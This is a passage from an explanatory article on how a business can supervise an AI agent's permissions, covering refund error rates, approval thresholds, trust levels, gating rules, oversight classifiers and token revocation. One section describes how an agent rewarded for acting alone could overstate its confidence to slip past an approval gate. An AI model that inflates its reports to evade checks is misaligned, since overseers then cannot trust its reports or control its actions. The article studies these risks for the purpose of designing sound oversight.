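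Errors also come in clusters. One misread policy can spoil every refund in a batch, so ten refunds under that policy are closer to one test than to ten. If refunds come in batches of m and their errors have correlation ρ within a batch, n refunds are worth about

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With batches of ten and a correlation of 0.2, 750 clean refunds count as about 270, and the upper bound is 1.1% instead of 0.4%. If each batch succeeds or fails as a whole, they count as 75 and the bound is about 4%. Clustering makes losses lumpier as well, since a single planted instruction could trigger a hundred bad refunds in an afternoon.

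The old rate can also become irrelevant when the model, a tool or the mix of customers changes, as the gap between 17% and 81% suggests for a change of tasks. The shop should record the model and tool versions with each action and start a new count after a major change, perhaps with a lower permission level in the meantime. It should also keep reconciling refunds after the reviews stop. If the mismatch rate jumps to 2%, a shop that checks every completed refund will find the first bad one after about 50 refunds on average, compared with about 1,000 if it samples one in 20.

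### Giving the results back to the agent

Results can also go to the model so that it can correct itself. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated multi-turn tasks. In that paper, "calibration" means choosing the right kind of action (calling a tool, asking a question, refusing or confirming), not matching stated confidence to results.

In one test, the model had stopped and written a summary when the task required another tool call. The researchers replaced the summary with the tool results so far and a fixed instruction to retry, then let the model continue. On the basic tasks, this raised Qwen3-8B's rate of correct completion by 11.5 percentage points but lowered ToolACE-2-8B's by 21.0 points, because the retry led ToolACE-2-8B to make a harmful call it had originally avoided. GPT-5.4's rate barely changed.

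The opposite fault is a tool call where the model should have asked or refused. They compared two remedies for it. The first, withdrawing the call and telling the model to respond without a tool, usually produced more correct questions and refusals, but the share of completed tasks fell in 11 of 12 comparisons. Much of that drop came from interventions on turns where a tool call was right. The second replaced the call with a fixed refusal only on the turn where a call was wrong. With this remedy, completion rose in 11 of 12 comparisons and was unchanged in the other.

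A shop couldn't copy the second remedy directly, because it relies on the benchmark's labels to find the right turn. Zhao and colleagues present both remedies as diagnostic tests, not as fixes for a running system. Because the results differed between models, a correction that helped one model may harm its replacement, so the shop should test it again whenever it changes models.

### Predicting what the user would allow

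A new user has no record, and asking about every action would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tried to predict the user's answer. They asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about sharing data with tools such as a bank or a travel service, choosing to share always, share this once, refuse this once or never share. In five questions, the assistant asked for data it didn't need.

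These mistakes made people more careful. When requests included unneeded data, the proportion of participants who never chose "always share" rose from 17.2% to 25.6%, and the proportion who never chose "never share" fell from 32% to 21.2%. The scenarios were imaginary, so the numbers may differ for people whose own data is at stake.

The predictor combined a language model, which received the user's earlier decisions and a short description of the user, with a recommendation algorithm, which supplied the decisions of people with similar histories. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Accuracy was 94.4% on the 25.9% of requests where its confidence was highest, which would leave the user to decide the rest. Accuracy was 66.9% without the user's earlier decisions and 77.7% with decisions from one to four earlier queries.

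Participants allowed 69% of the requests in the test data, so approving every request would have scored higher than the predictor did without history. But it would also have granted every request users wanted to refuse, whereas the predictor wrongly granted 30.6% of those without history and 15.2% with the full history. The test data also left out every answer that applied only once, and those are probably the cases people found harder to decide.

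Even for high-confidence predictions, the error rate is 5.6%, which is 14 times the 0.4% threshold. If all these errors were wrongly granted permissions, the cost rule would favour automatic decisions only when a wrong grant is less than about 18 times as bad as asking the user. That may be true for a film preference but not for a passport number. A correct prediction can also repeat the user's mistake. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed certain data, they shared it about 78% of the time, and a model trained on their answers learns to share it too.

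### Asking the agent how confident it is

An average error rate doesn't distinguish routine refunds from doubtful ones. The agent may have information about a particular refund that the record lacks, so a shop could ask it for a confidence figure and require approval below some level. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that the reliability of such figures depends on the tools the agent uses. Agents were overconfident when they used tools that retrieve evidence, such as web search, because the results were noisy, while tools that verify an answer, such as running code, kept their confidence closer to their actual accuracy. Training that rewarded accurate confidence narrowed the gap between the two.

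Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, argue that such training stops being enough once the agent also gains from acting alone. They consider three properties:

- Helpfulness: the agent chooses the action with the highest task reward.
- Calibration: its stated confidence equals the action's true chance of success.
- Autonomy: it acts without needing approval.

They prove that an agent can't fully have all three if some tasks are harder than the approval threshold allows. Suppose the best action for a task has a true chance of success below the threshold. A fully helpful agent must choose that action, and a calibrated one must report its true chance, so the agent has to ask for approval. It can avoid asking only by exaggerating the chance or choosing an easier, less useful action. This part of the proof nearly restates what a threshold is for, and the result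 about the agent's incentives is more useful.

Suppose training penalises inaccurate confidence with the Brier score, the squared gap between the report and the outcome, and also rewards the agent when it gets to act. If p is the true chance of success, r the report and t the threshold, the agent's expected payoff, leaving out a term that doesn't depend on the report, is

−C(r − p)² + A if r ≥ t, and −C(r − p)² otherwise,

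where C is the weight on calibration and A the reward for acting. Reporting p truthfully costs nothing but earns no A when p is below t. Raising the report to exactly t earns A and costs C(t − p)². Exaggeration therefore pays whenever A > C(t − p)².

When thresholds are strict, an agent loses very little by exaggerating. Suppose success means that a refund stays within its grant, so that a 0.4% mismatch limit requires 99.6% confidence. An agent with a true 95% chance of success has to overstate it by 0.046 to pass, and the squared gap is only 0.002. If A is just 1% of C, the agent gains by claiming 99.6% whenever its true chance is at least 89.6%. A gate designed for a 0.4% mismatch rate would then pass refunds with a mismatch rate of up to 10.4%.

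The shop could raise the threshold to compensate. Lovén and colleagues show that the right increase is √(A/C), which is 0.1 in this example, or 10 percentage points. A shop that wants 80% confidence can demand 90%, but one that wants 99.6% would have to demand 109.6%, which is impossible.

The proof that the three properties can't all hold together assumes only that the truth is the unique best report under the score and that some tasks fall below the threshold. For the agent to have an incentive to exaggerate, approval must also depend on its report, and the agent must gain from approval. The model treats each decision separately, so the agent has no reputation to protect. It also assumes that the agent knows its true chance of success and the shop doesn't, although Lovén and colleagues argue that training can push reports upwards without the agent deliberately calculating anything.

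Calibration here has to hold for each action, not just on average. Suppose 90% of refunds are certain to be correct and the other 10% each have a 97% chance of being correct. An agent that reports 99.7% for all of them is right on average and clears the 99.6% threshold every time. The agent would pass a standard calibration check, but the shop couldn't use its reports to pick out the doubtful refunds.

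Verified outcomes limit the agent's incentive to exaggerate, because larger exaggerations bring larger penalties, and they help the shop detect exaggeration. They don't remove the incentive, which exists even though the model already scores every report against the actual outcome. The number of outcomes needed for detection grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the size of the exaggeration. By the bound in the proof, about 2,400 outcomes are enough to detect a five-point exaggeration with 5% error rates. Detection takes fewer outcomes when the agent claims near certainty. If it claims 100% and the true rate is 95%, about 60 outcomes give a 95% chance of at least one failure.

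In an experiment with 540 configurations, Lovén and colleagues had language models generate several answers and kept the one that scored highest. The results supported all five of their hypotheses, and two other model families gave similar results. The experiment only selected among finished answers, so it doesn't show whether a deployed agent would learn to exaggerate to gain autonomy. Much of today's training doesn't score calibration, so the overconfidence it produces has a simpler cause, people's tendency to prefer confident answers.

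The shop can avoid the problem by ignoring the agent's confidence and setting approvals from its own reconciled record, but it then treats all refunds of the same kind alike. Lovén and colleagues propose two other solutions. The first fixes in advance which actions the agent may take alone and sends the rest to a competent person, with an outside mechanism enforcing the split. The second has a separate critic report the confidence, trained only for accuracy and with no reward for approval. The critic needs as much information about the action as the agent has, and even modest noise in its estimates lets through some actions that belong below the threshold.

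Claude Code's auto mode divides roles similarly, although its classifier gives a verdict rather than a probability. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for its own approval. When Anthropic included those explanations and the tool results, the classifier did worse on the real cases of overstepping.

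## Raising and lowering an agent's permission level

A shop can use its agent's measured error rate to decide which refunds need approval, but that rate may change over time. Several designs therefore give each agent a permission level and raise or lower it as evidence comes in. At level 2, for example, the support agent might draft refunds for a supervisor to approve, while at level 3 it might pay refunds of up to $40 by itself. A level works as a standing approval because it determines in advance which permissions the system grants without asking anyone.

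### A readiness score with six levels

Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, studied a rule of this kind called TRAP. At each check, it combines three estimates between 0 and 1 into a readiness score

g = 0.5T + 0.3S − 0.2R,

where T is trust in the agent, S is the stability of its operation and R is the risk of the current situation. Cut-offs at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 divide the scores into six levels, from 0 (least authority) to 5 (most).

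Suppose the support agent has T = 0.9, S = 0.8 and R = 0.3. Its score is 0.45 + 0.24 − 0.06 = 0.63, which corresponds to level 3. The shop then finds a duplicate refund, so trust falls to 0.6 and risk rises to 0.6. The new score is 0.30 + 0.24 − 0.12 = 0.42, which corresponds to level 2.

The agent's level doesn't simply follow its score, because TRAP has separate rules for lowering and raising it:

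- If the score has fallen by more than 0.10 since the last check, the level drops at once to match the new score.
- If the score is at least 0.05 above the top of the current level at three checks in a row, the level rises by one.
- Otherwise the level stays the same.

The agent's score falls by 0.21, from 0.63 to 0.42, so the agent moves to level 2 immediately. Level 2 ends at 0.50, so the agent needs three consecutive scores of at least 0.55 to return to level 3.

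| Check | Score | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 3 | Starting level |
| 2 | 0.42 | 2 | Fell by more than 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 2 | Below 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 2 | One qualifying check |
| 5 | 0.57 | 2 | Two in a row |
| 6 | 0.58 | 3 | Three in a row |

At check 3 the agent has a score of 0.52 and is at level 2, but an agent whose score had fallen gradually from 0.63 to 0.52 would still be at level 3. In the simulations, 46% to 69% of the conditions that recurred did so at two or more levels, depending on how finely the researchers grouped similar conditions. An auditor therefore can't infer an agent's present condition from its level.

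Shihab and colleagues took the weights, cut-offs and margins from an earlier study as design values, without fitting them to data. They also do not specify how to measure T, S and R for a real agent, or which permissions each level should carry.

### What the simulations found

The main experiment used 100 simulated histories of 100 checks each. Conditions worsened suddenly at check 40 and began to improve at check 60. TRAP lowered the agent's permission level at check 40 in every history. A symmetric version, which needs three checks in a row to lower the level as well as to raise it, took two checks longer. During the 20 bad checks, the agent had more authority than its score supported for an average of 0.8 checks under TRAP and 9.8 under the symmetric version.

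TRAP also first raised the level again sooner, after 10.7 checks on average instead of 17.1, though it did not necessarily restore the agent's original authority sooner. Both versions raise levels by the same rule, so TRAP probably did so earlier because it had cut the level further and had a lower cut-off to meet. In 65 of the 99 histories where both versions raised the level again, they did so at the same check. A larger share of TRAP's increases came while trust was still below 0.60 (55.5%, compared with 48.0%).

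TRAP did worse than the symmetric version when conditions worsened gradually. The researchers spread the same decline over 5, 10 or 20 checks, and TRAP lowered the level in only 4 of 300 runs because it reacts only to a sharp drop from one check to the next. On average, the agent had too much authority for 15.9 to 18.9 of the 20 bad checks, compared with about 10 under the symmetric version. In the refund example, the agent would stay at level 3 even if three successive drops of 0.07 took its score from 0.63 to 0.42. This is a serious fault for a shop, since an agent may well get worse slowly as products and policies change. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger based on how low the score is, but haven't tested it.

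They also varied one setting at a time to see how much the results depended on it:

| Setting | Values tested | Average checks until the first increase |
|---|---|---|
| Margin for raising the level | 0.03 to 0.07 | 9.2 to 12.6 |
| Qualifying checks in a row | 2 to 4 | 9.5 to 11.7 |
| Drop that lowers the level | 0.05 to 0.15 | 10.7 throughout |
| Weights | four combinations | 10.0 to 12.6, in no steady direction |

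Every setting lowered the permission level immediately because the sudden decline was larger than any of the tested limits. The tests therefore don't show how large a decline should lower the level. All the inputs came from one random-number stream and one type of simulated decline, and the tests did not involve an agent.

### Why levels fall fast and rise slowly

Zagarella (2026), in *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions*, describes a similar asymmetry as a general rule for agents. For each class of action, the rule sets whether the agent acts alone, drafts the action for a person to confirm, or waits for a person's authorisation. One failed check immediately raises the required oversight by one step. Oversight is lowered again only after the share of passed checks has stayed above a threshold for a set number of evaluation cycles. The paper's justification is that a missed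 safety problem usually does much more harm than some extra review.

When failures are rare, one failure is also much stronger statistical evidence than one success. Suppose the shop wants to know whether its agent's mismatch rate is 0.1% or 1%. A mismatch is ten times as likely at the higher rate, while a clean refund is only about 1% more likely at the lower one. It takes about 250 clean refunds to offset the evidence from one mismatch, so a rule that gave successes and failures equal weight would restore authority much too soon.

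Zagarella's document is an individual Internet-Draft from August 2026, not an adopted standard. It reports no experiments and leaves the thresholds, number of levels and waiting period to whoever deploys it. It is also unclear about how much failure should increase oversight. In one place, a single failed check increases it. In another, oversight increases when the pass rate falls below a lower threshold, which might not happen after one failure in 100.

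Slow recovery creates unnecessary work for supervisors when the failure was a false alarm. Suppose the duplicate refund in the example was an error in the payment company's export. Risk returns to 0.3 at the next check, but trust rises by only 0.01 per check, about the average pace in Shihab and colleagues' simulations. The score reaches 0.55 at the fourteenth check, and the agent returns to level 3 at the sixteenth. With one check a day, a supervisor would have to approve more than two weeks of refunds because of the export error. If the shop notices the error and resets trust to 0.9, TRAP still takes three checks to restore the level.

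False alarms can also keep a faultless agent at the lower level most of the time. Suppose one flag lowers the level, 300 unflagged refunds in a row restore it, and the checker wrongly flags 0.5% of proper refunds. An agent that never makes a mistake then has the higher level only when none of its last 300 refunds were flagged, which is 22% of the time (0.995³⁰⁰). If the rule required 50 unflagged refunds instead, the agent would have the higher level 78% of the time. Zagarella warns that too long a waiting period makes recovery from a false failure disproportionately slow, and advises matching the period to the severity of the action. The shop could also lower the level at once, have someone examine the flag the same day, and restore the level if the flag was wrong. The shop would still respond quickly to flags, but false alarms would keep the agent at the lower level for much less time.

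### Conditions that a high score can't offset

A weighted sum lets a good value make up for a bad one. With trust, stability and risk all at their maximum of 1, the TRAP score is 0.60, so an agent in the riskiest possible situation can still have level 3. *Trust Is Not a Score* objects to this kind of trade-off. Its runtime assurance contract replaces the total with a set of mandatory conditions, called gates, and permits a consequential action only if every applicable gate passes. The system needs evidence that

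- the action is within the agent's limits, or a person has approved it
- the information behind it is fresh and traceable
- the record of the action is complete and its sources are valid
- the model or tool is eligible for this task in its current version
- a qualified reviewer can respond in time, if the action needs review
- no earlier failure on the same task remains unresolved.

A gate with a missing or unknown result counts as failed, and what happens next depends on the gate. If the customer's record is out of date, the agent may refresh it and try again, up to a fixed number of attempts. If no reviewer is available, the action waits or stops, and the system never approves it automatically. An approval applies only to the versions of the rules, information and proposed action that the reviewer examined, so it lapses if any of them changes before the action runs. Scores can help decide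 which cases go to a person, but a high score can't override a failed gate.

The main test used file changes proposed by a coding agent, with 87 constructed violations and 87 harmless changes. A scoring rule using the weights and threshold from a vendor's published example let through 80 of the violations. The gates let through seven at first, and none after the paper's author, Serhii Zabolotnii, extended their detectors to cover the missed cases. The gates also refused two harmless changes. A separate set of 18 hand-written event sequences tested what happens when evidence goes out of date. The full contract gave the intended response in all 18, while gates with no memory of earlier versions and approvals did so in 12.

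### The case for scores

The strongest reply comes from the same experiment, in which Zabolotnii also searched for the best weights and threshold. The resulting score made the same decision as the gates in every case. He proves when this happens. Suppose each detector reports 1 for a problem and 0 otherwise, and the score rule refuses an action when the weighted total reaches a threshold τ.

1. If no detector fires, the total is 0 and both rules allow the action.
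2. If τ is no larger than the smallest weight, any single detector brings the total up to τ, so both rules refuse.
3. If τ is larger than some weight, a problem that sets off only that detector passes the score rule but fails the gate.

In the published example, the weights are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and the threshold is 0.6, so no detector can stop an action alone. A threshold of 0.25 or less fixes this, but the score then behaves like a set of gates, because a good result from one detector can't make up for a bad result from another.

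The proof covers only yes-or-no detectors. The case for scores is stronger when the evidence is uncertain, since several weak warning signs may together justify a review that none would justify alone. Gates can also refuse too many proper actions. If an action must pass six independent gates and each wrongly refuses 2% of proper actions, together they refuse about 11%. A reasonable compromise is to use gates for the few conditions that should always block an action and a score for everything else.

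Neither the gates nor the tuned score can stop a violation that no detector finds. When a model from another company wrote 124 new cases without seeing the detectors, both methods let through the same 35 of 79 violations. After Zabolotnii removed test errors and cases that the detectors weren't meant to catch, 16 of 62 violations still got through. In another test, on simulated code merges, a separately written system that followed the same policy did as well as the contract. Better detectors would therefore probably help more than a different way of combining their results.

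### Evidence that stops applying

An agent's record can be accurate and still be a poor guide to what it is doing now. Suppose the support agent handled refunds well during ordinary months, and then a product recall brings in many unusual claims. The record is still correct, but it comes from different conditions. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, counts evidence only if it is both valid and applicable. Evidence is valid if it is authentic and in date, and applicable if the present situation meets the conditions under which it was collected.

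The system uses this evidence to determine which claims about the agent are supported, such as "this model trades safely in normal markets". A policy then turns the supported claims into permissions, within a ceiling set by the person responsible. The policy sets permissions such as allowed actions, spending limits, approval requirements and the use of real money separately, so it can reduce some and leave the others alone when a claim loses its support.

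Shajari tested the design on a simulated trading agent. In normal markets, the agent could place live orders of up to $10,000 without approval, under a ceiling of $30,000. When the simulated market shifted to conditions that the evidence didn't cover, the agent could only propose practice orders of up to $1,000. The agent regained its original permissions when the market returned to normal. Its model, instructions, tools and credentials stayed the same throughout.

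In another test, a more tolerant policy applied to the same facts let the agent keep trading live, with a $5,000 limit. The new limit depends on both the loss of evidence and how much risk is acceptable, which someone still has to decide. Replacing the agent's model also reduced its authority, while changing a dashboard's colour theme had no effect.

It makes sense to restore authority immediately here, because the agent had done nothing wrong. A shop could use both approaches, restoring authority slowly after a mismatch and quickly when unusual conditions end.

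These scripted checks tested whether the software followed its own rules, in one domain and with a simulated broker. They didn't test gradual increases in authority, which the design also allows. The system can react only to changes that it observes and that somebody has linked to the evidence. If nobody recorded that the refund record applies only to ordinary trading months, a product recall won't change the agent's permissions.

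### Small refunds and large ones

All these designs can go wrong when most of the evidence comes from low-stakes actions. Suppose the support agent proposes 990 refunds of about $40 and 10 of about $4,000. If it oversteps on 0.1% of the small refunds and 30% of the large ones, the shop should expect about four mismatches in total. That overall rate of 0.4% looks good despite the high rate on large refunds.

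TRAP has one trust value for the whole agent, so hundreds of small refunds would also raise its authority over large ones. The risk term offers limited protection, because raising R from 0.3 to its maximum of 1 lowers the score by 0.14, which would move the agent in the earlier example down only one level. Zagarella's rule adjusts each class of action separately, which helps only if the shop puts large refunds in their own class.

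An assurance contract can require review for every refund above $500, whatever the agent's record. It can also limit a model's eligibility to certain tasks, but *Trust Is Not a Score* doesn't specify how much evidence a rare task needs. In Shajari's system, the shop could state that evidence from $40 refunds doesn't apply to $4,000 ones. But someone has to write that condition, and Shajari treats the broader question, whether evidence represents a particular action, as an extension to the model.

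Separate records prevent small refunds from hiding errors in large ones, but the shop may still have too little evidence about the large ones. After ten large refunds without a mismatch, the true mismatch rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. The shop can collect more evidence from simulated cases or by comparing the agent's proposals with supervisors' decisions. But simulated customers may be easier to handle than real ones, so for rare, costly actions it's simpler to set a fixed ceiling, regardless of the agent's record, and have a person approve everything above it.

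### The people who approve

Lowering an agent's permission level sends more decisions to people, whose trust in the agent may be too high or too low. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that tries to detect and correct such misplaced trust. It keeps estimates, from 0 to 1, of how much the user trusts the system (H) and how much trust the system deserves (M). The user is over-trusting if H − M exceeds a threshold and under-trusting if it falls below the negative of that threshold.

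Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, with 144 recorded steps in total. The researchers secretly added flaws to some answers and improved others. They set M by judging these changes themselves and estimated H mainly from whether the person accepted each answer.

Measured trust didn't change after 16 of 25 deliberate drops in quality. A standard warning to check the output carefully left trust unchanged at 21 of the 26 over-trusting steps where it appeared alone. Correcting the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap in all six cases of over-trust, while adding an explanation did so in one of four. But the corrections worked by raising M, which made the answer more deserving of trust and didn't necessarily make the user more careful. In three of the six cases, the user's trust also rose.

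Corrections narrowed the gap in two of three cases of under-trust. Ding and colleagues recommend explanations for under-trusting users, but the study tested this in only one case, and the explanation didn't narrow the gap. The researchers also chose when to intervene, so even the larger differences may have other causes. The participants were judging answers, which may not resemble approving payments.

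The study is more useful as a warning about trust scores. The chatbot's initial M of 0.925 came from a general knowledge benchmark, while users began with an average H of 0.658, so the chatbot classified all 15 users as under-trusting before they had asked anything. Legal errors seemed most serious, so the researchers had also set the strictest threshold for legal tasks, but those tasks triggered the fewest interventions because the gaps between M and H happened to be smaller. A shop that chose TRAP's cut-offs by intuition could be surprised in the same way.

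Approval habits also change with experience. Anthropic's testers rejected fewer of the planted dangerous commands as a session went on, while participants in the study by Wu, Yang and colleagues grew more careful when an assistant asked for data it didn't need. Neither result shows how habits develop over months of use.

The decline in Anthropic's test is a problem for any system that responds to mismatches by asking for more approvals. If a cut from level 3 to level 2 sends a supervisor 200 refunds a day instead of 20, the supervisor may examine each one less carefully just when the agent needs closer attention. *Trust Is Not a Score* partly addresses this by making actions wait when the review queue is too long, but a short queue can mean that someone is approving everything without reading it.

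Careless approvals can also raise the agent's permission level again. If the shop counts each approved refund as a success, a supervisor who approves everything gives the agent a perfect record, and the system soon stops requiring approval. The shop should raise the level only on results that someone has checked independently. It can measure the supervisor's attention by occasionally inserting a clearly wrong refund that can't be paid. If the supervisor approves several of these, the shop should leave the agent's level where it is and give each supervisor fewer refunds to review.

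## How a revocation reaches every place that honours the permission

When a supervisor cancels a grant, or the agent loses a permission level because of a mismatch, the approval system updates its own record. The gateways that allow the agent's calls often work from copies of that record, so the agent can still use the permission until every gateway has replaced or discarded its copy.

### Why a deleted grant can stay in use

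Suppose the agent has a standing grant to pay refunds of up to $40 by itself, and its calls go through two gateways. At 9:00 each gateway fetches a signed copy of the grant, valid until 17:00. The copies save a network request on every refund and let the shop keep working if the approval system goes down. At 14:30 the supervisor notices several wrong refunds and deletes the grant. Neither gateway needs to contact the approval system before 17:00. Each copy still has a genuine signature and hasn't expired, so both gateways keep allowing refunds.

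*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), the OAuth standard for cancelling tokens, requires the authorisation server to invalidate a token immediately, but acknowledges that in practice the invalidation may have reached some servers but not others.

### How many actions can get through

Let v be the highest rate at which the agent acts, and T the time from the revocation until the last gateway enforces it. The agent can start at most vT actions in that time, so

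actions after revocation ≤ v × T.

If the agent pays up to six refunds a minute and the gateways stop at 17:00, T is 150 minutes and the bound is 900 refunds. At $40 each, the shop could lose up to $36,000. If the gateways enforce the change at different times, the shop can get a tighter bound by multiplying each gateway's rate by its delay and adding the results.

T must include every source of delay. *VERA* (2026), a paper on withdrawing authority that one agent has passed to another, plans for v × (TTL + δ) actions. TTL, or time to live, is how long a copy stays valid, and δ is the time the revocation takes to spread. The two are added because a gateway might renew its copy from a server that hasn't yet received the revocation.

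Short delays in revoking a permission hardly mattered for people, but they matter a great deal for software because it can make many more requests before the revocation takes effect. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, compares a person who makes about one request a second with a program that makes 10,000. A 60-second delay allows about 60 requests from the person and 600,000 from the program.

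The formula counts actions but does not measure harm, and even a single action, such as an email to the wrong person, may be harmful. It also leaves out requests that passed a gateway before the gateway learned of the revocation. Only a check at the commit point can stop those requests.

### Four designs

The shop can reduce T, or it can limit the number of actions directly.

| Design | Most actions after revocation | If the network fails | Cost to legitimate work |
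|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation message | v × delivery time | A gateway that misses the message allows calls until its copy expires | None |
| Short lease | v × (lease + spreading time) | Calls stop when the lease ends | Work stops in any outage longer than the lease |
| Check on every use | v × time from check to effect | The gateway must allow or deny without an answer | A delay on every call, and refusals in any outage if the gateway denies |
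| Limit of n uses | n | Calls stop when the agent has used up the limit | A pause for renewal after every n uses |

Every design must make the choice in the third column. A gateway that has lost contact with the approval system can't tell whether nobody has revoked anything or a revocation message got lost. It must either refuse some valid calls or risk allowing some whose permission has been revoked.

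### Revocation messages

Under the OAuth standard, an application sends the authorisation server the token it wants to cancel. The server must be able to cancel refresh tokens but is only advised to support cancelling access tokens. If the server returns an error code that means it is unavailable, the application must assume that the token still works. A success code does not prove that the server cancelled a working token, because the server also returns it for an invalid token, such as when the application sends the wrong string.

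The standard lets applications cancel their own tokens, which is little help when the application itself can't be trusted. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a way for an outside party, such as a security team's software, to cancel all of a user's tokens at once. The server must cancel every refresh token and make the user log in again, but cancelling access tokens is again optional. The server's success code means only that the process has begun. An optional second message reports that it has finished, but the server can send this without confirmation from any gateway. The proposal was an individual draft that expired in August 2026.

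The Shared Signals Framework carries news of a revocation between organisations as signed events. The OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group* won approval for three final specifications in September 2025. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP) (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the event types for access decisions. A "session revoked" event ends a login session, and a "token claims change" event reports that a value in a token, such as a user's role, has changed.

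The second type suits a shop that wants to lower the agent's refund limit and leave its other permissions alone. But the OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) doesn't mention changed claims. It lists the minimum features products need to work together, and describes uses for revoked sessions, changed credentials and changes in a device's compliance. The shop would also have to write software to match each session or token to its own grant numbers.

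The design limits what the sender learns about delivery. Backman, Jones and colleagues, in *Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP*, tell the receiver to check an event, store it and reply at once, leaving all other processing until afterwards, so the reply goes out before the receiver has told any gateway. Once it has replied, the receiver can't count on the sender to transmit the event again. It may also ignore events that don't interest it, because they are "not commands".

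Messages are quick and don't disrupt legitimate work, but if one is lost, the old permission stays in force with no warning. Racioppi adds a safeguard to Mandato, the system of signed mandates, that makes the proxy refuse calls when its list of revocations is older than a set limit. In the example, a limit of two minutes would cap the exposure at 12 refunds, plus any allowed because a revocation was missing from the list. However, any outage longer than two minutes would stop the agent. Racioppi has not yet tested this safeguard.

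### Short leases

With a lease, the approval system doesn't need to send a revocation message, because each gateway's copy of the permission expires unless it is renewed. If each copy lasts five minutes and the approval system stops renewing it at 14:30, both gateways stop honouring the permission by 14:35. At six refunds a minute, at most 30 get through in that time, worth $1,200. The average would be about half that, since a revocation usually arrives partway through a lease.

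Each gateway now has to renew its copy 12 times an hour, and legitimate work depends on the approval system being available. If that system fails for 20 minutes, the agent is idle for at least 15 of them. An eight-hour lease would probably have kept the agent working through the outage, so the shop has to weigh losses from idle time against losses from late revocation.

Surapani and colleagues note that a token can also expire in the middle of a task and force a new authorisation that doesn't recover what the task was for. They add that if a person has to approve each renewal, people get tired of approving and start granting broad "remember my approval" permissions. Automatic renewal avoids this as long as the original grant still stands, and five-minute leases are only practical with it.

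### A check on every use

The gateway can instead check with the approval system before each call that the grant is still active, as some OAuth services do with access tokens. A revocation can still come too late if it arrives between the approval system's response and the moment the call takes effect. This gap is often a fraction of a second, but it can be much longer if the call waits in a queue.

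The shop also has to decide what the gateway does when its revocation check gets no answer. A gateway that *fails closed* denies the call, and one that *fails open* allows it. Failing open keeps the shop running, but anyone who can block the check can keep a revoked permission working for as long as the block lasts.

In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) simulated ten revocation designs on the same calls to 1,000 gateways. When one path in five was blocked, checks that failed closed refused 20% of legitimate calls. Checking every use also took 600 messages per gateway, compared with six for gateways that read a signed log of revocations every ten seconds. A shop might accept the refusals and extra messages for a $4,000 refund and use leases for small refunds.

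### A limit on the number of uses

A grant can also carry a fixed number of uses, after which the agent must ask for more. Parakhin proves that this limits the exposure however fast the agent acts:

1. The approval system issues permission for n uses.
2. The agent has made k of them when the supervisor revokes the grant.
3. The agent can make the remaining n − k uses without contacting anyone.
4. It then has to ask for more, and the approval system refuses.

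The number of actions after revocation is n − k, which is never more than n. A faster agent only reaches the refusal sooner.

The bound applies to one permission with one counter. If eight gateways each hold a copy with 50 uses, the agent could make 400 calls. A shared counter fixes this, but if the gateways reserve each use from it, as Zhou and Zhang propose, they must contact it on every call, and the shop loses the benefit of the cached copy. Dividing the 50 uses among the gateways in advance avoids the extra traffic, but one gateway may run out while another still has uses left.

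A slow agent, by contrast, could keep a revoked permission for 50 days if it has 50 uses left and issues one refund a day. A grant with both a use limit n and a lease caps the exposure at the smaller of n and v × T in both cases.

Parakhin puts the overhead of renewal at 1/n for a limit of n calls, or 2% for a limit of 50 and 10% for a limit of 10. This figure measures extra requests and doesn't include time spent waiting. An agent that makes 100 calls per tick (the simulation's unit of time) uses up 50 in half a tick. If it then waits one tick for each renewal, the duration Parakhin assumes, it is idle two-thirds of the time. It could renew before running out, but then it might hold nearly two batches of calls when the revocation comes.

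### The customer-records simulation

Parakhin, an engineer at the identity company Okta, compared the designs in simulated business settings. In the main setting, an agent updates customer records at a constant 100 actions per tick, and the authority revokes the agent's permission at tick 0. A message takes five ticks to arrive.

| Design | Setting | Bound from the formula | Simulated actions |
|---|---|---|---|
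| Revocation message | 5 ticks to arrive | 100 × 5 = 500 | 500 |
| Periodic check | Every 23 ticks | 100 × (5 + 23) = 2,800 | 2,400 |
| Lease | 60 ticks | 100 × 60 = 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Use limit | 50 uses | 50 | 50 |

All four results stay within their bounds, and three equal them. Parakhin also reports an exact match for the fourth, the periodic check, but gets it by entering a network delay of one tick in the formula when the scenario sets five. The paper calls this design "check-on-use", but the agent checks only every 23 ticks, so the simulation includes no design that checks every use.

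Ten runs of each design gave identical numbers because nothing in this setting is random. The simulation shows that the program does the arithmetic correctly, but the arithmetic would hold without the simulation. The 120-fold gap between 6,000 and 50 actions depends on the chosen settings. A lease of half a tick would also admit 50 actions, and at one action per tick the 60-tick lease would admit 60, only 10 more than the use limit.

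The use limit had no advantage in a slower setting, where ten banking agents acted about once every two ticks. It admitted 32.3 unauthorised actions on average, compared with 29.9 for a lease that had 20 ticks left and 14.9 for a message. In another setting the use limit admitted 184 times fewer actions than a lease, but that lease lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation only 300, so the lease could never expire. These results support a use limit only for fast agents.

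### The comparison with computer memory

Parakhin derives the designs from the older problem of keeping processors' copies of data consistent. Each processor in a computer keeps copies of recently used data in its own small memory, called a cache. When one processor changes a value, the copies in the other caches are out of date, just as a gateway's copy of a grant is after a revocation.

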